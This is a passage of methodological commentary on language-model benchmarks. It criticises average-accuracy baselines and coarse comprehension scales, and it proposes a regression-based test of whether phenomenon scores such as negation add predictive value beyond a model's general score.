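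The study's comparison with average accuracy is uninformative because an average assigns every item the same chance of success, which always gives an AUROC of 0.5. A better baseline would combine one difficulty rating for each item with one ability rating for each model. Each random forest predicts which items one model will get right, so a good result could come largely from items that are hard for every model. Such a result does not prove that two models with equal averages have usefully different profiles.

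The scales are too coarse to distinguish linguistic phenomena. A single scale covers all of verbal comprehension, with none for negation, quantifiers or word order, so "The dog chased the cat" and "The dog did not chase the cat" might well get the same rating. Suite builders could add scales for such features, but they would need to check that the ratings separate them reliably.

### A study of phenomenon scores

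Researchers could settle whether phenomenon scores are worth reporting by adapting Zhu's prediction test. They would need item-by-item answers from at least a hundred different models, many of similar overall strength. They would also need two tests of each phenomenon, built by different people with different sentences, so that agreement between the two tests could not come from shared templates.

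To test negation, they would predict accuracy on one negation test, N₂, in three ways:

N₂ = a + bG + error;

N₂ = a + bG + cN₁ + error;

N₂ = a + bG + cQ₁ + error.

G is accuracy on a broad test, N₁ is accuracy on the other negation test, and Q₁ is accuracy on a quantifier test of the same length as N₁. The numbers a, b and c are fitted separately for each formula, using models that are not in the error comparison.

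The formula with Q₁ is a control, because any additional test can improve the prediction a little by measuring general strength more accurately. A negation score is useful beyond measuring general strength only if N₁ lowers the error more than Q₁ does.

Each phenomenon would need several hundred varied items, because noise in a small test could hide a real benefit. Zhu's result reversed with a different prediction method, so the researchers should choose their method in advance.

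They should also take pairs of models with nearly equal general scores and count how often the model with the higher N₁ does better on N₂. A rate near 50% would mean that the negation score doesn't help predict which model in a pair will do better. Repeating the count with negated sentences from ordinary documents in place of N₂ would show whether any advantage extends beyond purpose-built tests.

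Scores for some phenomena might improve predictions more than others. For example, negation scores might add nothing to a general score, while scores for presupposition or swapped subjects and objects might add a lot. Leaderboards could then report the general score along with the few phenomenon scores that improve predictions.
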